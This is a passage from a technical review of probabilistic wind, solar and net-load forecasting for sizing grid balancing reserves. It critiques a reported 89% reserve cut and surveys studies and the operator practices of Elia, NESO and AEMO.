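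Ignoring correlation can also lead to too much reserve, as Yao and colleagues found when they set one reserve level for a whole day. That level depends on the largest error in any of the 24 hours, and drawing each hour's error independently gives 24 separate chances of an extreme one. With an accepted shortfall rate of 10%, independent sampling led to 9.43 kW of reserve for their small cluster, and the actual shortfall rate was 3.3%. They then kept the same hourly distributions but rearranged the samples so that their ranks followed the pattern of past errors. The reserve fell to 7.59 kW and the shortfall rate rose to 7.6%, closer to the accepted 10%.

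Similar methods can link separate forecasts across places as well as hours. *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems* (Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian copula to do this for 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms in the central United States. The copula draws correlated normal values and converts each into the matching quantile of its own forecast. A VRNN generates paths without this extra step, but recalibrating its hourly intervals does not correct errors in the correlation it has learned between hours. If it has learned a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring hours when the true value is 0.9, a store sized to cover 97.5% of the model's 24-hour totals would run out on about 6% of days.

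The share of time that output is low also can't replace a simulated path, because it doesn't show how long each lull lasts. Di Persio and Ghadiri (2026), in *Weibull-Stationary Stochastic Differential Equations for Conditional Long-Horizon Wind Power Forecasting*, report that one Kelmarsh turbine produced no more than 500 kW in 53.9% of ten-minute periods in January 2021. That could mean one lull of almost 17 days or hundreds of short ones, and these would require vastly different amounts of storage to guarantee a steady 500 kW. They recommend calculating the accumulated deficit along each simulated path and sizing the storage from the distribution of those totals.

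## What did a US test of reserve savings show?

Kundu and colleagues estimated how much reserve the VRN3P project's forecasts would save by simulating Portland General Electric's service area in 2020. They reported average cuts of 89% in upward and 86% in downward "day-ahead scheduling reserve", the capacity an operator sets aside the day before to cover the gap between forecast and actual net load. The cuts are so large because the model's errors were far smaller than a benchmark from California. They did not test whether the smaller reserve would have been enough.

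### How the calculation worked

The project used GRAF-Plan, a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Ghosal, Campbell and colleagues (2023) present it in *Grid Reserve and Flexibility Planning Tool (GRAF-Plan) for Assessing Resource Balancing Capability* as a way to plan reserves for grids with a lot of wind and solar power. Samaan and Campbell (2025) report in *Evaluating Balancing Reserve Requirements for WECC 2034 ADS Case* that planners for the western US grid use the tool, and that PNNL has checked its method against the balancing capacity that was actually used by five operators and utilities, which do not include Portland General Electric.

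For the benchmark, the calculation went roughly as follows.

1. Take the recorded hourly net load for the Portland area in 2020.
2. Draw random forecast errors from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, linking each hour's error to the one before.
3. Add the errors to the recorded net load, which gives a synthetic day-ahead forecast. Make 30 of these for each month.
4. For each hour of the day, find the capacity that covers 95% of that month's imbalances.

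For VRN3P, the team replaced the synthetic forecasts with samples from the model's own forecast distribution. The two sets of errors had these properties:

| | Benchmark | VRN3P |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation (% of the year's highest net load) | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| Correlation between neighbouring hours | 0.92 | 0.68 |

Portland General Electric (2024) reports a peak load of nearly 5,000 MW. On a system of that size, the standard deviations are about 110 MW for the benchmark and 23 MW for VRN3P. If the errors are normally distributed, covering 95% of upward needs takes about 181 MW with the benchmark and 38 MW with VRN3P.

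The average cut ranged from 80% to 91% across months and from 79% to 93% across hours of the day. Kundu and colleagues also describe the hourly cuts as roughly 60–80%, which doesn't fit averages of 86% and 89%. Elsewhere they give 60–95%, which could be the range for individual hours in particular months.

The hourly reductions also differ between upward and downward reserve. In the 19th hour of the day, upward reserve fell by 89% and downward reserve by 79%. If the benchmark was symmetric, the remaining downward reserve in that hour was about twice the upward reserve. In the second hour, downward reserve fell by more than upward reserve. The forecasts were probably biased or skewed at some times of day, even though the average error over the year was zero.

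### Why 89% is hard to explain

If two sets of errors have the same shape, the reserve needed for a given reliability is proportional to their standard deviation. The expected cut is therefore

1 − 0.46 / 2.2 = 79%

That would leave 21% of the benchmark reserve, while the reported upward cut leaves only 11%. The difference may come from how the tool links errors between hours. A simple way to do this is

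e(t) = ρ·e(t−1) + new random shock

where e(t) is the error in hour t and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring hours. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, the errors settle at a larger one, s/√(1 − ρ²). Using 2.2% for the shocks by mistake would give the benchmark errors a standard deviation of 5.6%. The VRN3P samples came straight from the model, so they would escape this inflation, and the apparent cut would be 92%.

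This is only a guess. The usual remedy is to multiply the shocks by √(1 − ρ²), as Samaan and Campbell do in their formula for minute-by-minute solar noise, but Kundu and colleagues do not give the formula for the 2020 run. A few very large forecast errors may instead have raised VRN3P's standard deviation without moving its 95% limit much. The reserve would then be small because it did not cover the worst hours.

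Other sources of error should have made the cut smaller than 79%. The benchmark study also counted errors in forecasts of large wind and solar farms, while VRN3P forecasts only demand minus rooftop solar. Samaan and Campbell's 2034 planning case has 717 MW of wind in the Portland area, and they assume hour-ahead wind errors have a standard deviation of 8% of capacity, or 57 MW. Adding independent errors of that size to both forecasts gives totals of 124 and 61 MW, a 50% cut. Day-ahead wind errors would be larger. An 89% cut is therefore hard to reach unless the comparison left out most of these errors.

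The cut also applies to only one type of reserve. Operators need "load following" capacity to cover differences between the hourly and five-minute schedules, and "regulation" to cover changes within each five-minute interval. They also need reserves for plant failures. A better day-ahead forecast does little to reduce any of these needs.

### A California benchmark for an Oregon utility

The benchmark comes from Argonne National Laboratory's *Hydropower Value Drivers* (2023), a study of what makes hydropower plants valuable to the grid. According to Kundu and colleagues, that study applied forecast errors from California's system operator, CAISO, to every balancing area in the western grid. This approach doesn't show how much one utility would save by replacing its own forecast, though it may be adequate for modelling prices across a region.

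Forecast errors from California could overstate or understate Portland's. In Samaan and Campbell's 2034 case, rooftop solar capacity equals 65% of peak load in CAISO's area and 3% in Portland's, so cloud should cause larger errors in California. But California's peak load is about 11 times Portland's, and local errors cancel out more over a larger area.

The dataset that the project used for net load included a fairer benchmark. It comes from the US Energy Information Administration, which collects a day-ahead demand forecast from each balancing area (EIA, 2016). The matching demand figure is metered generation minus net exports, according to Catalyst Cooperative's *core eia930 hourly operations*. Solar power that customers use at home lowers this figure, so it is close to the project's definition of net load. Comparing VRN3P with Portland's own forecasts would have kept the region, year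 and quantity the same.

Using 2020, the first year of the pandemic, was probably less of a problem, since there is no clear sign that the pandemic inflated the benchmark. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) found that the pandemic had a limited overall effect on day-ahead demand forecasts, though errors were larger before May. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors in New York and Florida, but in California the average error from January to April was considerably smaller than a year earlier.

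### Are the model's errors believable?

An error of 0.46% is surprisingly small for a day-ahead forecast. Samaan and Campbell assume a standard deviation of 2% for hour-ahead net-load forecasts in 2034, and VRN3P's day-ahead errors would be less than a quarter of that. Their assumption is for a grid with more solar power, but forecasting a day ahead should still be harder than forecasting an hour ahead.

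One possible reason is that the model had already trained on some of the hours it forecast. Kundu and colleagues do not say how they split the 2020 data into training and test sets, or which version of the model they used. The data were hourly, and the full model did worse than a simpler one in the project's other test on a year of hourly data.

The method can also reward a model whose samples spread too little. Suppose the real errors have a standard deviation of 60 MW, but the samples have a standard deviation of only 23 MW around the central forecast. If GRAF-Plan sets reserve from the spread of the samples alone, the operator holds 38 MW instead of the 99 MW required to cover 95% of upward needs, and would be short in about 26% of hours.

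If the tool instead compares each sample with recorded net load, the real errors count as well. The combined standard deviation is √(60² + 23²) = 64 MW, which gives 106 MW of reserve. That is enough, but the comparison is still unfair because an equally accurate model with the right spread, 60 MW, would get 140 MW of reserve. The overconfident model would therefore appear to save about a quarter. Kundu and colleagues' description fits this second reading better, since they refer to errors between the day-ahead and real-time stages.

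The results for the Portland area don't include interval coverage, so it is unclear whether the samples were too tightly bunched. The project's earlier tests on buildings produced intervals that were too wide, and this run may have had the same fault. But those tests used different data, so their coverage doesn't show whether the Portland intervals were calibrated.

The next table shows how much the saving depends on these choices. It assumes normal, independent errors on a 5,000 MW system. The 75 and 50 MW figures are invented, to represent a better benchmark and a model that does worse on new data.

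| Benchmark error (MW) | Model error (MW) | Wind error in both cases (MW) | Cut in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 23 | 0 | 79% |
| 75 | 23 | 0 | 69% |
| 110 | 50 | 0 | 55% |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 33% |
| 75 | 50 | 57 | 20% |

A 20% cut would still be valuable, but it would be very different from what the project reported. None of the assumptions behind the 20% figure seems far-fetched.

Even with a fair benchmark, the experiment would mostly test accuracy. GRAF-Plan sets one reserve level for each hour of the day in each month, so the 6 p.m. reserve is the same every day in January, even when a storm is coming. This averages out day-to-day differences in the model's forecast distributions.

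### Reserve as a stand-in for cost

The project aimed for a 5% reduction in the operating cost caused by forecast errors, averaged over at least six months. Kundu and colleagues instead define the financial impact as the percentage cut in reserve. They say the run emulated Portland General Electric's participation in CAISO's real-time market, but they report no trades, dispatch costs or simulated shortages, so we can't conclude from the 89% figure that the project met its target.

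The Argonne study could have made a first estimate of the saving in dollars by running its production cost model with both sets of reserves. This type of model finds the cheapest way to run power plants while meeting demand and reserve requirements. Finding the cost of shortages would have taken a further step, running the model with the actual forecast errors.

Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that most utilities, including Portland General Electric, do not use forecasts for individual feeders in their operating decisions. The team therefore had no existing practice to improve on at that level and turned to the whole service area. They also say that the results need closer review with stakeholders before anyone can tell what they mean for grid operations.

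The team calculated reserve requirements for its three simulated feeders. These were larger in summer and followed the daily pattern of solar output. There was no benchmark for the feeders, so the figures don't show whether the method saved reserves.

### What a decisive rerun would contain

A rerun should train the model on earlier years and test it on at least one later year, using only the weather forecasts available when the operator had to buy reserve. The main benchmark should be Portland's day-ahead forecast, with reserve based on that forecast's past errors for each month and hour. A second benchmark, such as quantile regression, would show whether the variational model improves on a simpler probabilistic method.

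The researchers should fix each day's reserve in advance and then replay what happened, including errors in wind and large-scale solar forecasts. They should count the hours in which reserve ran out and measure the size of the shortfalls. For a fair comparison, they could adjust both methods on an earlier year until they have the same shortfall rate, then compare reserve and dispatch costs in the test year. They should also let reserve vary from day to day and report, by season and hour, how often net load went beyond the exact quantiles used to set the reserve.

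In an earlier PNNL study, *Predicting Day-Ahead Regulation Requirement for the CAISO Balancing Area*, Makarov, Etingov and colleagues (2011) tested three ways of setting regulation reserve against CAISO's actual operating data. They found an average saving of 10% while still meeting the control standards of the time, and estimated that it could reach 30% under a new standard. These percentages aren't directly comparable with VRN3P's because regulation is a different kind of reserve. More importantly, Makarov and colleagues required the smaller reserve to meet a reliability standard, which the VRN3P test did not.

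Much of what is needed to rerun the test is already public. The demand data and Portland's forecasts are in the EIA dataset, and the code for *Forte*, the PNNL forecasting tool used in the project, is open source. A real reserve requirement may soon be available for comparison too. CAISO's extended day-ahead market opened in May 2026 with a new imbalance reserve product, S&P Global reported. *Extended day ahead market implementation update* (Abdul-Rahman, 2026), from March, listed Portland General Electric as due to join in autumn 2026.

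## Do better probabilistic forecasts make balancing cheaper or safer?

Simulations suggest that probabilistic forecasts can make balancing cheaper and safer, but the savings in operating cost are mostly a few percent and come partly from accepting more risk. Most of these studies take their forecasts from quantile methods, neural networks other than variational recurrent networks (VRNNs), or records of past errors, so they show the value of a good forecast distribution but not whether a VRNN can produce one.

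An operator can cut reserve by using a more accurate central forecast, by matching reserve to each hour's uncertainty, or by accepting more shortages. To compare the three with invented numbers, suppose forecast errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 40 MW in 80% of hours and 100 MW in the other 20%. The operator starts with the same upward reserve in every hour.

| Change | Average reserve (MW) | Hours with a shortage | Average shortage (MWh per hour) |
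|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| All errors 10% smaller | 106 | 2.5% | 1.1 |
| Reserve follows each hour's spread | 102 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| Operator accepts twice as many shortages | 87 | 5% | 2.3 |

Accepting more shortages cuts reserve the most but nearly doubles the missing energy. Setting reserve by each hour's forecast spread more than halves the missing energy, because this moves reserve from quiet hours to unsettled ones. A study that reports only the volume of reserve would therefore make the riskiest option look best.

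### Letting reserve follow the conditions

Costilla-Enriquez, Ortega-Vazquez and colleagues (2021), in *Operating Dynamic Reserve Dimensioning Using Probabilistic Forecasts*, found, using Californian data, that probabilistic forecasts reduced risk compared with methods that start from a single best forecast. *Machine learning derived dynamic operating reserve requirements in high renewable power systems* (2023) describes neural networks that turn ordinary median forecasts into distributions that change with grid conditions. The resulting reserves were usually smaller than those from existing methods and saved fuel in most hours. The saving can't have come from better median forecasts, because those stayed the same.

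Other US researchers used calibrated solar forecasts two hours ahead to estimate how much net load might differ from its expected value. They applied these estimates to California's flexible ramping product, through which the grid operator pays for capacity that can quickly follow changes in net load. The operator could then buy less of this capacity when the solar forecast's uncertainty was low, and would be warned when it was high.

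The 2016 simulations found that scheduling plants directly against scenarios can make extra wind reserve unnecessary, but this takes much more computing. DynADOR, a tool from the US Electric Power Research Institute, instead calculates an explicit reserve requirement that operators can use in their existing scheduling programs.

In 2026, Costilla-Enriquez and colleagues tested the method behind that tool on synthetic data for New York's 11 zones, based on 2019 weather. For each hour, the method finds past forecast errors made under similar conditions, such as a similar level of forecast wind, and sets reserve from their distribution. They compared it with a fixed reserve based on all past errors and with a method that assumes errors are normally distributed. All three aimed to cover 90% of errors. They repeated the test 100 times, each time setting reserves from 255 randomly chosen days and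 checking them on the other 110.

The new method needed less reserve than the fixed one and met the 90% target in all but two zones, where it fell slightly short. The normal method tended to cover more than 90%, because its intervals were wider than necessary in some conditions. Since every method used the same central forecast and target, most of the reduction should come from matching reserve to conditions. The team did not convert the reduction into money or simulate dispatch, so the test does not show whether balancing would cost less.

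It also provides little evidence about probabilistic forecasts, because all three methods used past errors. The team's comparison with probabilistic forecasts, described earlier, covered only one day, 14 July. Although this was the most uncertain day of the year, the forecast distributions were narrower overall than those built from past errors. The probabilistic forecasts may have been centred more accurately, or they may have been overconfident, in which case the smaller upward reserve was a risk rather than a saving.

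### Meeting a risk target without overshooting it

Changing the risk target can save more than refining the forecast. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (2026) starts from the requirement by Energinet, the Danish system operator, that reserve be 90% reliable. Choosing the reliability level that minimised total cost saved up to 14.47%, depending on the assumed penalty for shortfalls. Letting that level vary by hour of day saved only another 0.6 to 2.4%.

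The decision-calibrated sets of Stratigakos and colleagues also change the amount of risk, though less obviously. They size the sets by how often the schedules break a limit, whereas the usual method uses coverage. The main test used the four wind farms, but not the solar plants, of RTS-GMLC, a standard test grid with 73 nodes and 120 lines. It covered about 4,400 periods in early 2020, with energy and reserve scheduled 15 minutes ahead. The table gives results for ellipsoidal sets, with the usual method first in each pair.

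| Reliability target | Outcomes inside the set (%) | Schedules within all limits (%) | Cost per 15 minutes ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.6 / 62.8 | 93.2 / 83.5 | 44,270 / 41,740 |
| 90% | 92.5 / 79.4 | 95.1 / 89.9 | 46,120 / 43,270 |
| 95% | 95.7 / 88.9 | 96.0 / 94.4 | 47,910 / 44,810 |

Averaged over all set shapes and targets, the usual method cost about 5% more than the new method. On a smaller grid with five nodes and two wind farms, it cost about 0.7% more and overshot the target by 8.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for the new method.

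These savings come almost entirely from running closer to the target. Both methods use the same forecasting model and differ only in how large they make the set. With an 85% target, the usual method kept the large grid within its limits 94.2% of the time at a cost of $44,940. With a 95% target, the new method did so 94.4% of the time for $44,810, so the two schedules are practically the same. An operator could have made the same saving with the usual method by setting a lower target, if it had known how much lower, and the new method is a way to find out. The new method carries some risk of undershooting, as in the last two rows, where the ellipsoids narrowly missed their targets.

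Stratigakos and colleagues also tested whether it helps to let the shape of the set change with conditions. It apparently didn't help much on the large grid. With decision-based sizing and a 95% target, a fixed-shape ellipsoid cost $44,490 and stayed within limits 94.7% of the time, making it slightly cheaper and slightly more reliable than the adaptive one. The adaptive shape did slightly better on the small grid. Adapting might matter more a day ahead, when uncertainty probably varies more with the weather.

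### Reserve that the network cannot deliver

In 2018, full transmission lines made a significant part of California's ramping reserve undeliverable, according to Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026), in *Constructing Deployment Scenarios for Reserve Deliverability via Adaptive Robust Optimization*. They simulated a year of day-ahead scheduling on the RTS-GMLC grid, with 4 wind and 56 solar plants and 500 forecast scenarios for each hour.

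The baseline method set one reserve requirement for the whole grid and bought the reserve wherever it was cheapest. The second method also required the schedule to work in two extreme scenarios where every site errs in the same direction, which is similar to what some operators do now. The third searched for the pattern of errors that would be worst for the current schedule, added it to the scenarios the schedule had to handle, rescheduled and searched again. The results below are for a 95% reserve requirement and count only hours when the errors stayed within the range the schedule was designed to cover.

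| Method | Day-ahead cost ($ per hour) | Hours with undeliverable or insufficient reserve |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement for the whole grid | 68,240 | 16.9% |
| Two extreme scenarios | 69,660 | 2.4% |
| Search for the worst errors | 82,510 | 0.15% |

Raising the baseline's reserve requirement from 90% to 99% increased the day-ahead cost by 18% but left the failure rate at about 17%. Adding two extreme scenarios removed most of the failures for about 2% more. The full search cost another 18%. Over the hours in the table alone, the full search pays for itself if a megawatt-hour of violation costs more than about $14,000. The most damaging pattern often had errors in opposite directions at different sites, which the two extreme scenarios leave out.

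However, errors stayed within the planned range only 76% of the time, and the remaining hours matter more. In those hours, reserve failed 52% of the time with the two extreme scenarios and 40% with the full search. Over the whole year, reserve failed in about 14% and 10% of hours, respectively. Van Caelenberg and colleagues attribute the low coverage to the quality of the forecasts. Part of it may come from how the range is defined, since the errors at every location must stay within the spread of the 500 scenarios at the same time. Either way, better calibration would probably have prevented more failures than a better search.

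In *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization*, Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026) compared two ways of keeping reserve deliverable on a 29-node model of Great Britain in 2023. Only wind was uncertain, and the 95% intervals covered 93.7% of outcomes on average. The baseline method, inscribed boxes, assumes that using reserve can only make congestion worse. The other method, a scenario search, accounts for the fact that using reserve can also relieve a full line, such as when turning down a generator at the exporting end makes room on the line.

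With inscribed boxes, energy and reserve cost about 1% more on average than with the other method, and up to 17% more in some hours. Both methods used the same forecasts and met the same amount of reserve demand in all but one hour, so the other method's saving came from a better model of the network. Neither method made the system fully secure. Judging by the penalties, both left about 1,050 MW of downward reserve unbought in an average hour.

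It is less clear whether a forecast also needs the right correlations between sites. Manoharan (2026), in *The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios*, tested this on data from nine central and western European countries. One set of scenarios kept the real correlations between countries' forecast errors, and the other shuffled them but left each country's own distribution unchanged. Keeping the correlations reduced cost by less than 0.5% at realistic error sizes. The largest reduction, 0.64%, came when forecast errors were inflated to eight times their real size.

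*Decision-Focused Scenario Generation and Selection for Efficient and Robust Grid Dispatch* (2026) reports lower costs when one model forecasts all locations jointly. Of these studies, it comes closest to using a VRNN, because one of its three generators is a variational autoencoder. Manoharan reports a gain of 0.34 to 1.66 percentage points from joint forecasting, but notes that joint training may also have improved the forecast for each location.

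Manoharan's model includes no advance purchase of reserve, so it can't capture the problem seen in the 17% of hours on the RTS-GMLC grid, when reserve was bought in the wrong place. Its small figure is therefore not evidence that location is unimportant.

### Does a lower CRPS mean a lower cost?

A lower CRPS does not guarantee a cheaper decision, because the CRPS gives equal weight to every quantile, while a reserve purchase depends on one. With reserve price c_R, shortage cost c_S, need D and reserve R, the cost above that of perfect foresight is

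c_R·(R − D) if reserve is left over, and (c_S − c_R)·(D − R) if it runs out

Up to a constant factor, this is the standard measure of error for a single quantile, 1 − c_R/c_S. The CRPS is twice the average of that measure over all quantiles from 0 to 1, so a mistake at the 97.5% quantile has little effect on the CRPS.

In the earlier wind example, a model that gave a standard deviation of 70 MW when the true value was 100 MW raised the operator's cost by 25%, but it would raise the average CRPS by only 2.6%. If the overconfident model's errors were also 5% smaller than a calibrated model's, and it still understated their spread by 30%, its CRPS would be about 2.5% lower. It would still cost the operator 19% more than the calibrated model.

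Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, found similar reversals with real weather forecasts. They compared the European weather centre's ensemble with the machine-learning model ArchesWeatherGen on forecasts for 2021. The two had similar CRPS for temperature 15 days ahead. Using ArchesWeatherGen instead of the ensemble to decide whether to protect crops from frost led to costs up to 15% lower for hardy crops and up to 11% higher for sensitive ones.

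The differences were small for wind power, where the task was to choose how much output to promise, with a penalty for falling short. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds and that errors matter about equally across it, so overall accuracy is a fair guide. Setting reserve for rare shortages is more like the frost task, since it depends on one end of the distribution.

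Measuring coverage would expose the overconfident wind model, whose 95% interval contains only 83% of outcomes. But coverage is a poor estimate of grid reliability. In the RTS-GMLC test, sets that contained 63% of outcomes kept the grid within its limits 83% of the time. Raeth and Ludwig propose a more direct check, comparing the cost that the forecast implies for the chosen action with the actual cost. If the forecast implies $2,000 an hour and the operator keeps paying $3,000, the forecast has a calibration problem that matters, whatever its CRPS.

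Manoharan reports that a 12% improvement in the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several locations, changed operating cost by less than 0.1%. This is weaker evidence against the value of accuracy than it seems, because every model compared was already trained to minimise cost, and the score was an extra term that probably made up less than 1% of the training objective. Costs would hardly vary in such a test even if accuracy were valuable.

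### Training forecasts on the cost of decisions

If the CRPS rewards the wrong things, the model can be trained to minimize cost instead. The training program makes a forecast, schedules the grid with it, calculates what the schedule would have cost and adjusts the model's weights to lower that cost. When the model has limited capacity, this training can prioritize accuracy at the hours and quantiles where mistakes are expensive.

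Manoharan found that this reduced cost by 2.82% on a four-zone German grid, compared with training on the energy score, even though it worsened the energy score by 18.5%. On the larger European grid, the saving was 3.31%, rising to 5.19% when wind and solar output doubled. For the 14-node grid in the joint-forecasting study, Manoharan cites savings of 0.80 to 2.02%.

Some of Manoharan's saving may come from a crude reserve rule. The schedule always relies on wind and solar output one standard deviation below the forecast mean, which for a normal forecast means a 16% chance of falling short. Relying on one more megawatt saves fuel worth m and avoids a surplus penalty of 5 if the power arrives, but costs 80 if it doesn't. The best chance of falling short is therefore

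(m + 5) / (80 + 5)

The fixed margin is right only if m is about 8.5. For other values of m, a model trained on cost can shift its forecasts to make up for the wrong margin, which a model trained on accuracy can't do. An operator could get the same benefit by taking the right quantile from a calibrated forecast.

This would also explain why the saving on the European grid fell from 3.31% to 2.76% when the shortage penalty doubled to 160. Doubling the penalty cuts the cost-minimizing probability of a shortage by about half. If the fixed margin was too cautious at the lower penalty, it would be closer to correct at the higher one, leaving less for cost-based training to improve.

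The main objection to training a forecasting model on cost is that its forecasts then suit only one purpose. A model that has learned to understate wind because shortages are expensive will mislead a battery owner, or a trader who pays a penalty for surpluses. It can also become wrong for its original user when prices change or a new power line relieves a bottleneck. Raeth and Ludwig point out that, in theory, a forecast whose distributions are all correct gives the best decision for any cost function. Such a forecast is hard to achieve and harder to verify. A fair test would be to train a model under one set of prices and network limits, then use it unchanged under another.

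Cost-based training can also fail at the task the model is trained for. Stratigakos and colleagues tested two versions on their five-node grid, with a penalty for violating limits. With a reliability target of 70%, the better version achieved 94.4% at a cost of $166.58 per 15 minutes. Their own method achieved 95.5% at $165.12.

In that method, the wind forecasting model is trained without data on prices or power lines. Only the calibration of the set's size uses them, and it tests 40 candidate sizes on 1,500 past periods. If a line closes or reserve prices change, the operator can keep the forecasting model and repeat only the calibration. This requires up to 60,000 runs of the scheduling program, all of which can be done in parallel.

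## How do grid operators use forecast uncertainty today?

Grid operators in Belgium, Britain and Australia model how wrong their forecasts might be and use the results to set reserve or warn of a coming shortage. Their published methods all use simpler tools than a VRNN, such as looking up past errors in similar weather or predicting one quantile directly. Other operators may use VRNNs, since this sample is small. A VRNN could also be producing the wind and solar forecasts that these methods take as inputs, since the methods work with forecasts from any model.

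### Belgium's daily calculation

Before 7 a.m. each day, the Belgian grid operator, Elia, calculates how much reserve it needs for each four-hour block of the next day. Its *LFC block operational agreement* (Elia, 2024) describes the method. Elia opened this version for public consultation in December 2024, before sending it to the Belgian regulator, CREG, for approval.

The main input is two years of quarter-hourly imbalances, the gaps between supply and demand across the country. Elia removes periods with large plant failures because it models those failures separately.

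1. For each quarter-hour of tomorrow, find past quarter-hours with similar forecasts of wind, solar, demand and temperature at a similar time of day. One method picks the 3,500 closest records and another sorts all the records into 15 clusters. Elia combines the two selections.
2. Turn the imbalances in those records into a smooth distribution.
3. Build a second distribution for sudden losses of power plants and of the cables to Britain, based on what should be running tomorrow.
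4. Combine the two by convolution, split the result into shortages and surpluses, and take the 99% quantile of each.
5. Compare these figures with two minimums: the largest single loss that could occur, and the reserve that would have covered 99% of past imbalances. Keep the highest of the three.
6. For each four-hour block, use the highest quarter-hour.

To model failures in step 3, Elia assumes that a combined-cycle gas plant fails 5.2 times a year and that each failure affects the balance for eight hours. That adds up to about 42 hours a year, so the chance that such a plant is out at any given moment is about 0.5%.

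The minimums in step 5 limit how far the forecast can lower reserve. If the calculation gives 800 MW of upward reserve and the largest plant produces 1,000 MW, Elia needs 1,000 MW. A forecast of quiet weather can't reduce reserve below that level, although a forecast of unsettled weather can raise it. The forecast has more influence on downward reserve. The largest sudden surplus would come from losing the Nemo Link cable while it exports to Britain, so when Elia expects the cable to import, only the minimum based on past imbalances applies. Downward reserve also matters more each year. Elia (2026) describes excess generation in summer as a key concern for its control centre as wind and solar output grows.

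The 99% quantile is estimated from few observations. If half of the 3,500 closest records are shortages, the worst 1% of those shortages is about 18 quarter-hours, several of which could come from the same storm. Smoothing the distribution makes the estimate steadier but adds no information about the tail. A VRNN trained on the same two years would have the same problem.

Elia uses a different method to size the automatic part of the reserve, which follows the imbalance without waiting for an instruction from the control room. It predicts the 99% quantile of the need in each five-minute period with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It then multiplies the result by two factors, each between 0.8 and 1.2, which reflect how well it kept Belgium in balance over the past year and the past month. Poor control raises the amount, by up to 44% when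 both factors are 1.2. Like the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès, this scaling corrects the average over time but can't respond to a storm due the next day.

If the main calculation of forecast errors breaks down, Elia uses the closest records alone, and if that fails too, it uses a fixed distribution that it updates monthly. Staff have separate powers for events that the calculation doesn't fully cover, such as a storm that shuts down the offshore wind farms. Elia leaves such storms out of its "largest single loss". If the remaining risk stays above a set limit for at least two quarter-hours in a row, staff can warn the market and then start plants that are too slow to count as reserve. Elia must send CREG a report with its reasons and any lessons within 15 working days of starting such plants.

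The best-known evidence for the scheme predates its launch. In *Dynamic dimensioning approach for operating reserves* (2019), De Vos, Stevens and colleagues compared daily sizing with the old practice of setting reserve once a year. They concluded that daily sizing improved reliability management and lowered the average amount of reserve. The study was a proof of concept, and several of the researchers worked for Elia. For later changes to the scheme, Elia (2023) planned a three-month parallel run before launch and a yearly comparison of the calculated needs with what happened. Those checks are a better test because they use the forecasts Elia had at the time.

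### Britain's move from tables to a model

Britain's grid operator, NESO (formerly ESO), long used tables to set reserve. Staff prepared the tables before each clock change, using three years of records (ESO, 2024). Within each table, basic upward reserve varied only by time of day and between weekdays and weekends, and it never fell below 400 MW. Apart from a separate allowance for wind, reserve did not depend on the day's weather.

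The replacement is Dynamic Reserve Setting, which NESO developed with the Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy. NESO's *Probabilistic Machine Learning Solution for Dynamic Reserve Setting* lists a cost of £400,000 and dates of May 2021 to March 2024. The model starts with the reserve needed in an average half-hour at a given lead time, which is four hours for the Balancing Reserve product. It then adds or subtracts an amount for each condition, such as wind speed, temperature and time of day. It repeats this for several levels of risk, and its recommendations range from 400 to 4,000 MW.

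ESO's slides give two examples from the model. The figures are changes from the average half-hour.

| Day | Around noon (MW) | Around 19:30 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spring day | +350 | −650 |
| Stormy day | +700 | −50 |

On the normal day, the recommended reserve was higher at noon because solar output and its possible forecast error were both near their peaks. The recommendation fell by 1,000 MW in under eight hours as the sun set and the wind became steadier. A seasonal table could reproduce only part of that drop. On the stormy day, gusts and thick cloud raised the noon recommendation, and a lull in the wind later lowered it.

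According to NESO, the control room insisted that every recommendation come with an explanation, which is partly why the design is additive. That requirement would be hard to meet with a VRNN, because its latent variables rarely correspond to anything an engineer would recognise. However, such an explanation is not evidence of calibration, because the additive model can correctly attribute 350 MW to sunshine and wind and still start from an average that is 300 MW too low.

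Smith Institute's *National Energy System Operator* describes a dashboard on which users can adjust the recommended reserve and see how the change affects their risk. This seems a sensible way to handle overrides, since the engineer sees the risk of a lower figure before choosing it. The displayed risk is only as accurate as the model's quantiles.

It is less clear how far the model determines live purchases. When Balancing Reserve auctions began in March 2024, ESO aimed to buy a flat 400 MW in each direction, then move to a larger amount that varied over the day, and finally to a fully dynamic one. NESO has moved beyond the flat figure and now refines its volumes using the latest wind and solar forecasts, but this doesn't show how much it relies on the model. The Smith Institute estimates that the model would reduce reserve by more than 300 MW in every half-hour "once implemented into the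 live environment". This is a developer's projection, and it covers only the volume of reserve.

NESO has started extending the approach. Its *Regional Reserve (DRS)* is a £700,000 project to recommend reserve by location, which would help when reserve is stuck behind full transmission lines. Its new Slow Reserve service, which NESO (2026) scheduled to start on 31 March 2026, also has a published forecast of requirements.

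Woodhouse (2026) describes a larger plan called Volta, a new system for choosing which plants to run. It would include "probabilistic trajectories" of the grid's future state and optimisers that plan several time steps together. Of all the schemes here, Volta would be the most natural fit for a VRNN, because it would use whole paths and not only hourly quantiles. Woodhouse presents it as a vision, and the choice of forecasting model appears to be open.

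### Australia's shortage warnings

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) uses forecast uncertainty to decide when to warn of a shortage. Its warnings, called "lack of reserve" conditions, have three levels, and the third means that customers are losing supply or soon will. AEMO declares the first two when forecast spare capacity in a region drops below a threshold, which gives the market a chance to respond.

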